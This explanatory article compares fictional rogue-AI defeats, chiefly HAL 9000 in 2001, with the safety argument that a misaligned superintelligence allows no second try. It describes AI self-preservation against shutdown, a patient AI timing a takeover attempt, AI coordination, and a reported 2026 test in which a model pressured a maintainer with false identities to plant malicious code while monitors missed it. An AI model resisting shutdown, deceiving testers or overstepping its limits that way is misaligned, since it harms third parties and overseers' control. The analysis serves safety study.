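# Switching off the rogue AI: how fictional heroes win, and the safety argument that there is no second try

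## How stories about rogue AI usually end

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resists correction. Writers have featured such machines in films, series, novels and games for decades, and many of these stories end with the heroes shutting the machine down. In *I, Robot* (2004), set in Chicago in 2035, a company's central computer, VIKI, concludes that humans will cause their own extinction unless they are restrained. It takes control of the robots the company has sold to the public, which impose a curfew and overwhelm the police. A detective, Del Spooner, gets into the company's headquarters with two allies, fights his way to the computer's core and injects it with nanites, microscopic machines that destroy it. Every robot immediately returns to its normal programming.

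People usually defeat the rogue AI near the end of the story, often after earlier attempts have failed, by doing something that a few of them can do on the spot. They win in four main ways.

### Four ways to win

In a pull-the-plug ending, people cut the machine's power, disconnect it or destroy its hardware. *I, Robot* is an example, since the nanites destroy the hardware VIKI runs on.

In a virus ending, people get hostile code into the machine. The scientist in *Transcendence* (2014), Will Caster, continues after an upload as a mind inside computers and copies himself across the internet, so that nobody can simply switch him off. His opponents bring him down with a virus that they derive from his own source code. (Whether he deserved it is unclear. By the end he is repairing the Earth's ecosystems.)

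In a talk-down ending, a paradox, an argument or a lesson makes the machine stop itself. Pure examples are rarer in recent films than close variants. In *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), the robots cannot work out whether the family's dog is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread, and the puzzle short-circuits them. Coyle and Bahr (2026), in *AI might be watching you*, credit the family and the dog with winning the war. In *T.I.M.* (2023), a household robot becomes obsessed with its owner and turns violent. According to the technology site Verdict, she stops it with a spoken safe phrase. She does win by talking, but the phrase is closer to a voice-operated off switch than to an argument.

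The last form is the final fight, in which people or their allies destroy the machine's bodies in combat. Ultron, in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), begins as a global defence program and decides that saving the Earth means eradicating humanity. It builds an army of drones and lifts a large part of a city into the sky to drop it. The superheroes shatter the falling city, and one of them, an artificial being called Vision, destroys the last drone. *Atlas* (2024) ends with an analyst in an armoured suit beating the rebel AI Harlan hand to hand.

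A single story can combine these forms. In *I, Robot*, Spooner has to fight before he can inject the nanites. The winning side in *I, Robot*, *Age of Ultron* and *Atlas* also includes a friendly machine, so it is slightly generous to credit humanity alone with the victory. A robot named Sonny fetches the nanites, Vision finishes off Ultron, and the analyst in *Atlas* wears a suit run by Smith, an AI she has slowly learned to trust.

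### How often people win

In RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, Paula Murphy, who wrote a book on AI in film, calls the takeover plot the genre's most familiar trope. But it is only part of the genre. For *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, the writer of the newsletter Stat Significant trained a model to go through more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia. The model classed the AI characters as villains about half the time, a share that has stayed level for seventy years. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) summarises Nadine Hammele's book on Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s. Hammele found 29 films in which an AI endangers a whole society or particular individuals, 21 in which the AI needs freeing from humans, and 20 about love, family or friendship between the two.

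Hammele sorted films by the kind of story and the newsletter by the character of the machine, so neither shows who usually wins. A search for a scholarly count of endings found none.

*What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, an undated article by the science-fiction author Boyd, informally sorts 157 films by outcome. In 81, the AI becomes dangerous and somebody stops it. In 20, the machine wins irreversibly, and in the other 56 the AI causes no catastrophe on that scale. Excluding those 56, people win in 81 of 101 films, or about four in five.

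Boyd's tally has some inconsistencies. Elsewhere in the same article he gives the number of films as 61. He also defines a category for threats that are still active when the film ends, but his table has no row for it, so he must have counted films with open endings in another category. He counts the first *Terminator* as a threat averted ("Sort of"), although the nuclear war in its story has yet to happen. Another person sorting the same films would surely get different figures. The finding that humans win more often than machines looks more reliable than the exact ratio, because about thirty of the 81 human victories would have to be reclassified as machine victories to make the totals equal.

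Senses of Cinema's *AI at the Movies and the Second Coming* takes a different view of the trend. It contrasts earlier science fiction, in which humans often defeated the robots, with present-day films about an evolutionary shift. Its example is *Prometheus* (2012), in which a scientist and an android go on exploring space together. Boyd gives no breakdown by decade that could test this, but *Atlas*, released twelve years after *Prometheus*, has a thoroughly traditional ending.

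Victory may also be less final than it looks. Murphy uses the term "unfinal death" for film AIs that people appear to kill but that come back. In *Atlas*, the heroine has to kill one of Harlan's lieutenants twice. A count of wins that ignores sequels will include some that a sequel later undoes.

### Why writers choose it

Heroes usually win these stories, most plainly because their choices have to matter. If a machine has already won by the time anyone notices, the characters can't change the outcome and the writer has little left to tell. This can also distort forecasts. A disaster that kills everyone quickly and without warning makes a boring story, so people may underrate its likelihood. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes this error using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "good-story bias". Boyd adds a commercial motive, which is that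 total doom is hard to sell to audiences and hard to turn into a franchise. Verdict interprets the endings of *T.I.M.* and *Atlas* as reassurance that people can overcome even an evil of their own making. It would take experiments or surveys to show whether viewers take away that message.

The danger also has to be visible. Software running on servers gives film-makers nothing to show, so they tend to give it a body. Saffari and colleagues studied the 134 most highly rated science-fiction films on IMDb, and 74 of the 108 AI robots in the study had a humanoid shape, according to *Position* (2024), a paper about overblown claims for AI. Films can suffer without a visible villain. According to the Stat Significant analysis, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) spends its first hour on characters explaining a formless program to one another, and the program makes a dull villain.

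A body also gives the machine a location, which matters more here. People can shoot a robot, crush it or unplug it, and even a supercomputer in a film usually has a core that people can enter. Boyd calls the idea that "the system can still be located" a comforting fantasy, and points out that real systems are often distributed, duplicated and backed up. Films have moved some way towards showing this. According to Kurpicz-Briki, Hammele found that the threat in films from the 1970s to the 1990s came more from physical strength and resilience, and in the 2010s more from cunning, manipulation and networking.

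A plot that builds needs early defeats, and the heroes have to survive them. Ultron attacks the Avengers in their own headquarters and gets away. In Johannesburg his allies break up the team with hallucinations, and the heroes go into hiding on a farm. They don't learn that he means to exterminate humanity until Seoul, and then only because one of those allies reads his mind and changes sides. The heroine of *Atlas* loses her ship and nearly all of her comrades. Harlan captures her, extracts the codes he needs to get past Earth's defences and leaves her to die, which gives her time to escape. Each of these stories depends on people surviving a failure, learning from it and trying again. Some AI safety researchers argue that humanity would get no second try against a real system capable of defeating it.

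### Misalignment, and why a machine might resist shutdown

The makers of VIKI, Ultron and Harlan gave each of them a protective task. VIKI works under laws meant to keep humans safe, Ultron was meant to defend the planet, and Harlan was programmed to save humanity from risk. Each then decides that humans are the main risk to humanity or to the Earth.

The technical term for these AIs is "misaligned", meaning that their goals differ from those their developers or users intended. A misaligned AI may reason well and work reliably towards the wrong goal. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) found that nearly all careful accounts of the risk from very capable AI reject the uprising of hostile robots as a fantasy that projects human traits onto machines. The danger in these accounts is that a system indifferent to people could harm them because they are in the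 way of its goal.

Despite their reputation, fictional AIs seem to go wrong more often by misreading their instructions or weighing them badly than by acting selfishly. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to label the reasons for bad decisions by AIs and robots in 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction. The most common reason was misinterpreted directives, at 14.8 per cent, followed by utilitarian calculation (harming some for a greater total good) at 14.6 per cent and conflicting goals at 11.9 per cent. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent and self-interest for only 0.3 per cent. The labels are rough, and some of them overlap.

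A machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death. Suppose a system's only goal is to keep a warehouse full, and it picks whatever action makes that most likely. While it runs, it can order stock, and the chance of success is, say, 95 per cent. If someone switches it off, nobody orders stock and the chance falls to 10 per cent. The system will therefore favour an action that keeps it running, unless that action reduces the chance of a full warehouse by more than it adds, even though no programmer gave it a wish to survive. The same applies to curing a disease or counting grains of sand, since a system that is off can do nothing towards either goal. The reasoning does not hold if the goal is already met, if someone else would pursue it just as well, or if it includes stopping on request, which designers would have to build in successfully. Eden cites two versions of the idea,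 Omohundro's from 2008, in which self-preservation may be a basic drive of AI systems, and Bostrom's from 2014, in which it emerges in a superintelligent machine without anyone programming it. He also notes that Omohundro's argument rests on several assumptions. Whether a system with a reason to resist shutdown is able to do so depends on what it understands about its situation and what it can reach.

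### Five questions to ask of every story

If a misaligned machine has a reason to stay on, the heroes' success depends on circumstances the writer has arranged. The films in which people lose hint at what these are. Boyd finds that the AI in those films is often too deeply embedded to remove, or that people misunderstand the threat until it is too late. Five questions help identify the circumstances, and *I, Robot* can serve as a first test.

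1. Is the machine in one known place? VIKI's core is inside the headquarters of the company that built it, and Spooner can walk there. Will Caster, with copies of himself all over the internet, has no such address.
2. Do people recognise the danger before it acts? One man does. Alfred Lanning, the company's co-founder, sees what VIKI is planning, but it watches him so closely that he can raise the alarm only by arranging his own death and leaving clues for Spooner. Everyone else finds out when the curfew starts.
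3. Does it foresee the attempt and prepare? VIKI does so in part. It controls Lanning and sends robots to kill Spooner. It fails to deal with Sonny, whom Lanning built with no link to the company's network and with the freedom to disobey.
4. Can people manage without what it runs? Here they can. The company puts the robots into storage afterwards, and nothing in the film suggests that the city suffers much for it. The answer might be different for a machine in charge of a power grid or an air supply.
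5. If the attempt fails, can anyone try again? Probably not. By the time Spooner reaches the core, Lanning and the company's chief executive are dead and the robots have overrun the police, and the people who know that VIKI is behind it all are in the room with it.

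## Why a capable misaligned AI may allow no second try

Spooner probably had only one attempt at VIKI's core. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that a real AI could put humanity in the same position from the first time anyone ran it. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about advanced AI. His argument appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the range of abilities that people have. Point 3 is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", which is the first time they run an AI that could kill or disempower everyone if it were misaligned.

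### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Engineers usually get difficult things to work by trying them, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. AI developers can do the same while their systems are weak. If a chatbot behaves badly, its developers survive and can retrain it, and Yudkowsky accepts that they can gather all sorts of information this way.

He argues that the method stops working above a certain level of ability. One of his examples is a system that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on machines it hacked. If people run a misaligned system like that, it kills them, and nobody is left to learn from the failure and try again.

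Developers therefore have to learn what they need from systems too weak to kill them, then rely on those lessons with a system that could. Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will carry over. His most basic reason is that developers train a system by correcting its bad behavior, and they can't correct an action that has already killed them. A dangerous system would have to behave well because of training it received in safe conditions, and machine learning tends to be least reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

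A weak system may leave its operators alone only because it cannot get rid of them, so its good record is weak evidence about how a more capable successor would behave if it could. Yudkowsky also expects some problems to return in more capable systems after a first patch has suppressed them.

Other problems may not appear early. His example is a system that deliberately behaves better than it otherwise would, to deceive the people checking it. Lacking better information, he guesses that this problem comes about midway in the order in which the problems of very capable AI appear. About half of them would then emerge only after systems had begun to deceive their testers, which explains why he puts so little trust in a clean test record. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them realistically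 and find solutions that still worked on the real system.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is impossible. If people could go back in time four years whenever an AI destroyed everything, he writes, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. Heroes in some films get nearly this chance through time travel. Yudkowsky suspects the ideas that work are simple. He thinks that with a textbook from a century in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI that outthinks humanity as a whole) in six months. He would also count a powerful and useful system as a success if it had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

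Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect any superintelligence built with anything like current techniques to be misaligned and kill everyone. As Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they compare aligning a superintelligence to three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Defects in a distant space probe often appear only after launch. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can respond. A secure computer has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for unusual cases its designers missed, and with a superintelligence, that opponent may be the system they are trying to secure.

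Their online supplement applies this to testing. An AI that people can test safely "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill them all. Trusting methods that worked on the first to work on the second would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after testing it only on Earth.

### What a second try is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the number of tries. Suppose that each attempt to build a safe superintelligence succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

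1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.3, a single try succeeds 30 per cent of the time. With ten tries, the chance that they all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 97 per cent. The people in this example haven't become any better at the job. Even if p is only 0.05, fifty tries give them a 92 per cent chance. (Nobody knows the real value of p, and these figures only show how the formula behaves.)

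When several dangerous systems must all go right, the chance of success falls with each one added. If each of five systems has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all five are safe is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten systems it is 35 per cent. To raise the chance for all five to 90 per cent, developers would have to make each one about 98 per cent likely to be safe.

Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. His solution is for the first aligned system to do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. Only one system would then have to be aligned, but it would need to be powerful enough to be dangerous itself, so he rejects the idea of building only a weak, safe system.

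People learn from failures they survive, so their chances should improve with each try, which the assumption of independence leaves out. If the probability of success starts at 10 per cent and rises by ten percentage points after each failure, five tries give an 85 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 41 per cent without learning. The simple formula therefore probably understates the value of trying again after failures that people survive.

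Attempts can succeed or fail together when they share a cause. If "30 per cent" means a three in ten chance that a method works at all, using it ten times still gives only 30 per cent. Five AI systems built by the same method may likewise all be safe or all be unsafe, which raises the chance that all five are safe from 59 per cent towards 90. But if one fails, the others probably fail too, leaving people with no trustworthy AI to help contain it.

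The formula also leaves out the harm done by a failed attempt. A disaster that humanity survives could still kill millions of people or leave the survivors unable to try again.

### Whether there has to be a critical try

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that, in one sense, critical tries are everywhere. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if it contains deadly poison. People don't normally worry about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. The lack of a second try is frightening only if there is some reason to think that failure is fairly likely.

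Carlsmith adds that people do learn from failures short of extinction. For instance, they might catch an AI trying to take over and study its methods. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing. They do this by working beforehand in lower-stakes conditions, similar enough to the real ones to make them suitably confident. Carlsmith thinks the main worry is that people won't be able to practise this way with AI. That claim is separate from the claim that the first try has to succeed, and it needs its own defence. Yudkowsky tries to provide one with his points about new options and problems that appear late.

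Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of one AI, or a group of them, to take over the world if it tried. People are safe before AIs have this advantage because the AIs can't take over, but afterwards people are safe only if the AIs don't choose to. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AI agents (systems that act in pursuit of goals) would be involved and whether they would have to cooperate.

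| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | Whether people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from other AIs | Yes, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to work together do so | Harder, but people could rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them coordinating |
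| Short-term correlation | A set of agents all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because keeping the agents apart is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

In most films about a takeover, the AI has a unilateral advantage, or something close to it. VIKI, for example, runs the whole uprising from one core. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single AI from getting into that position, and he doesn't think this is hopeless. No human could take over today's world without the cooperation of others, and the same might remain true of each AI if power stays spread out and defensive technology keeps improving.

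Restraining a powerful AI may require other powerful AIs. People may need a superintelligent security system to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and if they can't understand an AI assistant's work, they may need another AI that can to supervise it. None of these guards could take over alone, but together they might hold more power than everything that could oppose them. Avoiding a unilateral advantage therefore tends to create the conditions for a coordination advantage. Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably have one eventually if development continues unabated, but he sees ways to delay this. Humans, software that isn't an agent, and tools that people can verify could do some of the guarding. The AI guards may also lack an unmonitored channel for conspiring.

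The two correlation advantages don't require the agents to conspire. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from a laboratory and copying itself across servers in one country, and another later doing the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. People may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins if the two are six months apart, but perhaps not if they are only days apart. A second try therefore requires enough time to respond, as well as survivors. A war or a natural disaster could make a grab for power attractive to many AIs at once, and so could seeing another AI attempt one.

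Carlsmith also warns that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, so they can't count on saving their most careful work for it. Success wouldn't end the risk either, since somebody might then build a more powerful system that also has an advantage. He leaves open how likely AIs with such an advantage would be to use it.

### Does gradual progress bring more tries?

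Yudkowsky and Soares claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Clara Collier disputes this in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She argues that the claim makes sense only if present systems are so unlike a superintelligence that people can learn nothing from studying them, an assumption she says the book barely defends. If AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, she argues, people will have more than one shot.

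Some of AI's history supports Collier's view. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has been in that range for years. Developers have also fixed failures along the way. Collier's example is "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage at a journalist. Such overtly hostile behaviour later became very rare in popular chatbots. She concedes that the techniques responsible may not work on much more capable systems.

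Other readers got stuck at the same place. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book for expecting a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first that are too powerful to stop. Without one, he argues, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question on a discussion forum, collects similar complaints from several reviewers. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself at explosive speed.)

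*Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), a reply on the same forum, compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth. People's experience with flying spacecraft is relevant, but if they detect the asteroid too late for a second mission, they get only one attempt. On this view, work on present AI is useful but insufficient. People may learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they gain no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

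The reply also suggests how smooth progress could still lead to a sudden takeover attempt. An AI with no realistic chance of taking over has little reason to plan for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned system values a successful takeover at 100, carrying on quietly at 60 and being caught in the attempt at 0. An attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. While that chance rises gradually from 10 to 59 per cent, the system behaves perfectly and its developers see nothing wrong. At 61 per cent it attempts a takeover, even though its goals haven't changed and its abilities have grown only slightly since the last reassuring test.

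The argument that there is no second try requires a patient AI that judges its chances of success well. An AI that misjudged them, or never worked them out, would attack too early and fail, and people could learn from that. The reply doesn't insist that the first dangerous AI will be patient, and says it is hard to judge how closely present models resemble that AI.

In the comments, Collier withdrew her claim that an intelligence explosion is essential to the book, but maintained that its argument needs some radical break between earlier systems and the dangerous one. She argued that gradual progress does not guarantee safety but means that people might be fine, and that this is enough to refute a book that says they will certainly die.

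She also argued that a misaligned superintelligence isn't necessarily able to take over the world. Takeover is hard, and much of the difficulty may have little to do with intelligence. The takeover in the book relies on advanced bioengineering, for example, and the biologists she has asked doubt that anyone could do that without many slow real-world experiments. There is also no fixed level of intelligence at which takeover becomes possible, because it also depends on what the AI is up against. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outdo human experts but can't defeat everyone, and thinks much will depend on how people respond while AIs are in that range.

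The reply's author then agreed that the book doesn't prove extinction certain, though the two still disagreed widely about how easy a takeover would be. Another participant defended the book by citing its examples of safeguards that had failed to carry over to new conditions. In one case, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for a drug recipe, and users later found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training. Collier answered that supervision had often worked too, and that many of the failures she knew of came from companies' incentives or a lack of effort.

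The two sides are partly talking about different numbers in the formula. The reply concerns n, which includes only attempts to build a system that could take over. Failure in such an attempt is final, however slowly people arrive at it. Collier's point about continuity concerns p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Practice on weaker systems could raise p, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't add another try. If practice raised p from 30 to 90 per cent, a single try would look far less alarming, but the chance of succeeding with five such systems in a row would still be only 59 per cent.

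Collier's point about the difficulty of takeover does affect n, and it is the stronger of the two. If the rest of the world is strong enough to defeat each AI, a misaligned superintelligence can make a real attempt, fail and leave survivors who know what happened. Carlsmith wants to preserve that situation when he argues against letting any one system gain a unilateral advantage. Whether it lasts depends on how quickly AI abilities grow compared with everyone else's defences, which neither Collier nor her critics can settle by argument.

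### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 people got some practice of the kind Collier has in mind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving AI agents a security challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately left them connected to the internet and had switched off safeguards that developers normally supply. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

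It did this to complete the exercise. AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment and no resulting real-world harm, and there was never any prospect of a takeover. The incident can therefore show how people handle an early failure, but not what would happen on a critical try.

People handled the incident fairly well. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed odd network traffic on 28 July, and stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI has since decided to restrict internet access during tests and to monitor them as they run. But the agents' conduct had begun on 25 July, and the monitoring that caught it was not designed to watch them. AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might have persuaded the maintainer to accept the code.

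In October a second account from AISI (2026) examined the part misalignment had played. The full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the incident in simulation and then placed eight models in 100 invented scenarios like it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60 per cent of samples. Newer Claude models did so in 1 per cent or fewer, and the newest of them, Opus 5.5, never did.

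This seems to be what Collier's argument would lead people to hope for. A model failed, everybody survived, and later models from the same company did better. However, the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that they were being tested for alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of samples. In the replays, models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

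This is close to the problem Yudkowsky expected to appear midway, in which systems behave well because people are checking. But here the models wrote their suspicions in reasoning the investigators could read, and a model may suspect a test without intending to deceive anyone. The practical effect for developers is still similar, because good behavior in a test is now weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

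OpenAI's newer models did no better than its older ones. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7 per cent of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The last figure is hard to interpret, since Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. Even so, six of the eight models, from two rival companies, attempted an attack at least occasionally. Developers who hope that one company's AI will restrain another's can't assume that the two will fail independently.

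In one experiment relevant to whether lessons carry over, investigators edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked after about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued attacking in every sample when it resumed the task. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in all but 3 of 25 cases. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

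That is Yudkowsky's worry on a small scale. Developers who had only asked Mythos 5 about such attacks would have been reassured. But investigators could discover the gap because they could safely run both halves of the experiment and repeat it as often as they liked.

The incident is also a modest example of the coordination that Carlsmith hopes people can prevent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. AISI hadn't planned for the agents to work together, but they did so through the open internet connection.

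Monitoring may not reliably catch such behaviour either. Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor for reviewing past activity would probably have missed Mythos 5's part in these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

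AISI concluded from the July incident that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within bounds. It can apply that rule to Mythos 5 because people can still cut the model's connection, stop its runs and refuse its code. Such measures could no longer contain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage.

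## 2001: A Space Odyssey (1968): the computer that can be disconnected

Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose story he developed with the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, has probably the most famous pull-the-plug ending in film. The spaceship Discovery One is carrying Dave Bowman, Frank Poole and three hibernating scientists to Jupiter. A computer called HAL 9000 runs almost everything on board, including the scientists' life support. HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake.

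### The sequence in the film

HAL reports that the AE-35 unit, a part of the antenna that keeps the ship in touch with Earth, will fail within 72 hours. Bowman goes out in a pod, a small craft with mechanical arms, and replaces the unit. He and Poole test the old one and find nothing wrong. Results from HAL's twin at Mission Control contradict the prediction, and Mission Control concludes that the ship's computer has made an error. HAL blames human error. It recommends putting the old unit back and letting it fail.

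The astronauts shut themselves in a pod to talk privately, and check that HAL doesn't respond to an order from inside. They agree to put the unit back, and that they will have to disconnect HAL if the unit keeps working. As *Reflecting on Hal-9000* explains, a computer that is wrong about one part could be wrong about the many other things it controls. HAL can't hear them, but it reads their lips through the pod's window.

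When Poole goes out to put the unit back, HAL drives Poole's pod at him and sends him tumbling into space. Bowman takes another pod to fetch him and, in his hurry, leaves his helmet behind. While Bowman is away, HAL cuts off the sleepers' life support. The fan critic E. W. Modemac, in *2001 and Beyond the Infinite*, notes that the warnings on the screen go from "critical" to "terminated" within a minute.

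Bowman returns with Poole's body and tells HAL to open the doors, but HAL refuses. According to a transcript on a University of Illinois page, HAL says it knows about the plan to disconnect it and that the mission is too important to let Bowman endanger it. Bowman says he will use the emergency airlock. HAL replies that this will be "rather difficult" without a helmet and ends the conversation.

Bowman lets go of the body and uses the pod's arms to open the airlock from outside. He then fires the explosive bolts on the pod's door, shoots across the gap without a helmet, and gets air into the airlock before the vacuum can kill him. He puts on a helmet, goes to the room that holds HAL's circuits and removes the modules one at a time. HAL pleads with him, sings and falls silent. A recorded briefing then plays, and Bowman learns the real purpose of the mission, which HAL had known.

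HAL therefore acts first to avoid being shut down, giving the reason described earlier, that a system can't complete its task if it is off. The film came out forty years before Omohundro's paper on the subject. The astronauts' caution also helped HAL. They wanted proof before disconnecting it, and to get it they had to send Poole outside, where HAL could kill him.

### The novel and an early script

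Clarke wrote his novel alongside the screenplay, and the two diverged. In the novel the ship is going to Saturn, and HAL doesn't read lips. The instruction to disconnect HAL comes from Earth, and HAL interrupts it by faking an antenna failure. HAL kills Poole during the repair and, when Bowman starts to wake the others, opens the airlocks and lets out the ship's air. Bowman survives by reaching an emergency shelter with its own oxygen and a spacesuit, so he never has to break back into the ship.

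Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey*, a copy of a screenplay with pages dated November and December 1965, is close to the novel here. Bowman himself proposes the disconnection to Earth by radio and doesn't try to hide it from HAL. After Poole's death he threatens HAL directly, demanding control of the hibernation equipment. HAL argues, then gives in and promises to follow all his orders. Its obedience gets Bowman to stop watching it, and soon afterwards it opens the doors to space. This is a small version of the deceptive good behaviour that worries Yudkowsky.

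The finished film never settles why HAL goes wrong. In the novel, HAL can't reconcile its general duty to report accurately with an order to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. In the script, Simonson, a specialist on Earth, gives the same explanation and adds that the prospect of disconnection was probably the final trigger. Simonson reasons that HAL had never been unconscious, so being switched off must have seemed like death, but admits that this is "very speculative". Modemac suggests that HAL was too proud to spoil a perfect record by admitting a fault.

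These different motives all lead to the same killings. The HAL of the script seems frightened, while the HAL of the film talks mainly about its mission until Bowman starts to disconnect it. Some of the change probably happened during filming. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *2001* says Kubrick and the actors devised most of the shipboard dialogue on set.

### Why Bowman wins

HAL has cameras and microphones all over the ship, but its working hardware is in one room that a person can enter. In the script, the hardware consists of hundreds of clear plastic blocks, each about four inches long, which float around Bowman as he pulls them out. According to *HAL Origins*, Kubrick and Clarke designed HAL this way because, like nearly everyone else in the 1960s, they did not appreciate that software can exist apart from any particular piece of hardware. If HAL could have run on another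 machine, it might have kept running after Bowman emptied the room.

HAL also has no copy able to intervene. Its twin is on Earth, and in the script a radio message takes half an hour to get there. The twin might not help anyway, since it has already contradicted HAL about the antenna. The Register's *2001* (2018), which draws on a visit to Kubrick's archive, describes an early draft in which a second HAL speaks up during the disconnection and sides with Bowman. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* says this second computer was included to explain the first one's behaviour. Kubrick and Clarke seem to have imagined copies as independent colleagues. Copies of a real misaligned system might well share its goals, in which case a second HAL would be another opponent.

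Finally, HAL wrongly assumes that Bowman can't get back into the ship without a helmet. The pod has explosive bolts, and the airlock opens by hand. Modemac points out that the film shows the warning sign for the bolts well before Bowman needs them. HAL runs the ship, so it had even more reason than the audience to know about them.

The crew and Mission Control only partly recognise the danger. Bowman and Poole suspect a fault rather than hostility, and after the attack on Poole, Bowman still relies on HAL to help him find the body. In the script, Mission Control is even less worried, reporting that such errors are not unknown in the newest HAL computers and have never affected the rest of their work.

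The crew can manage without HAL, but barely. In the script, HAL warns Bowman that disconnecting it while they are out of contact with Earth will leave the ship "a helpless derelict". He does it anyway, then switches on the emergency power and closes the doors from a manual control board. The ship's designers had planned for losing the computer, whereas in some later films the computer's makers include no off switch.

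If Bowman had failed, he couldn't have tried again, since HAL had already killed everyone on board who might have helped him, but the rest of humanity could have. HAL has something like a decisive strategic advantage over five people in a spaceship, but not over the Earth. Clarke wrote a second try in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's creator travels to the ship, traces the breakdown to the contradictory orders and restarts the computer, which then sacrifices itself to let the new crew escape.

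The misjudgement is the mistake a more capable system would most easily have avoided, perhaps just by waiting. In the script, the whole crew is due to hibernate for about five years after a hundred days of exploration, until another ship collects them. HAL would then have had the ship to itself. The argument about the antenna had also been settled in HAL's favour. When HAL reports that the unit has really failed, the picture from Earth drifts off the screen, and Bowman apologises and tells HAL that his confidence in it is fully restored. HAL then kills Poole on the next trip outside.

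Waiting would have been somewhat risky for HAL, because Mission Control had just begun to study how to run the ship from Earth. But HAL had already cut the connection and won back Bowman's trust. HAL lacks the patience an AI would need for the no-second-try argument to apply to it.

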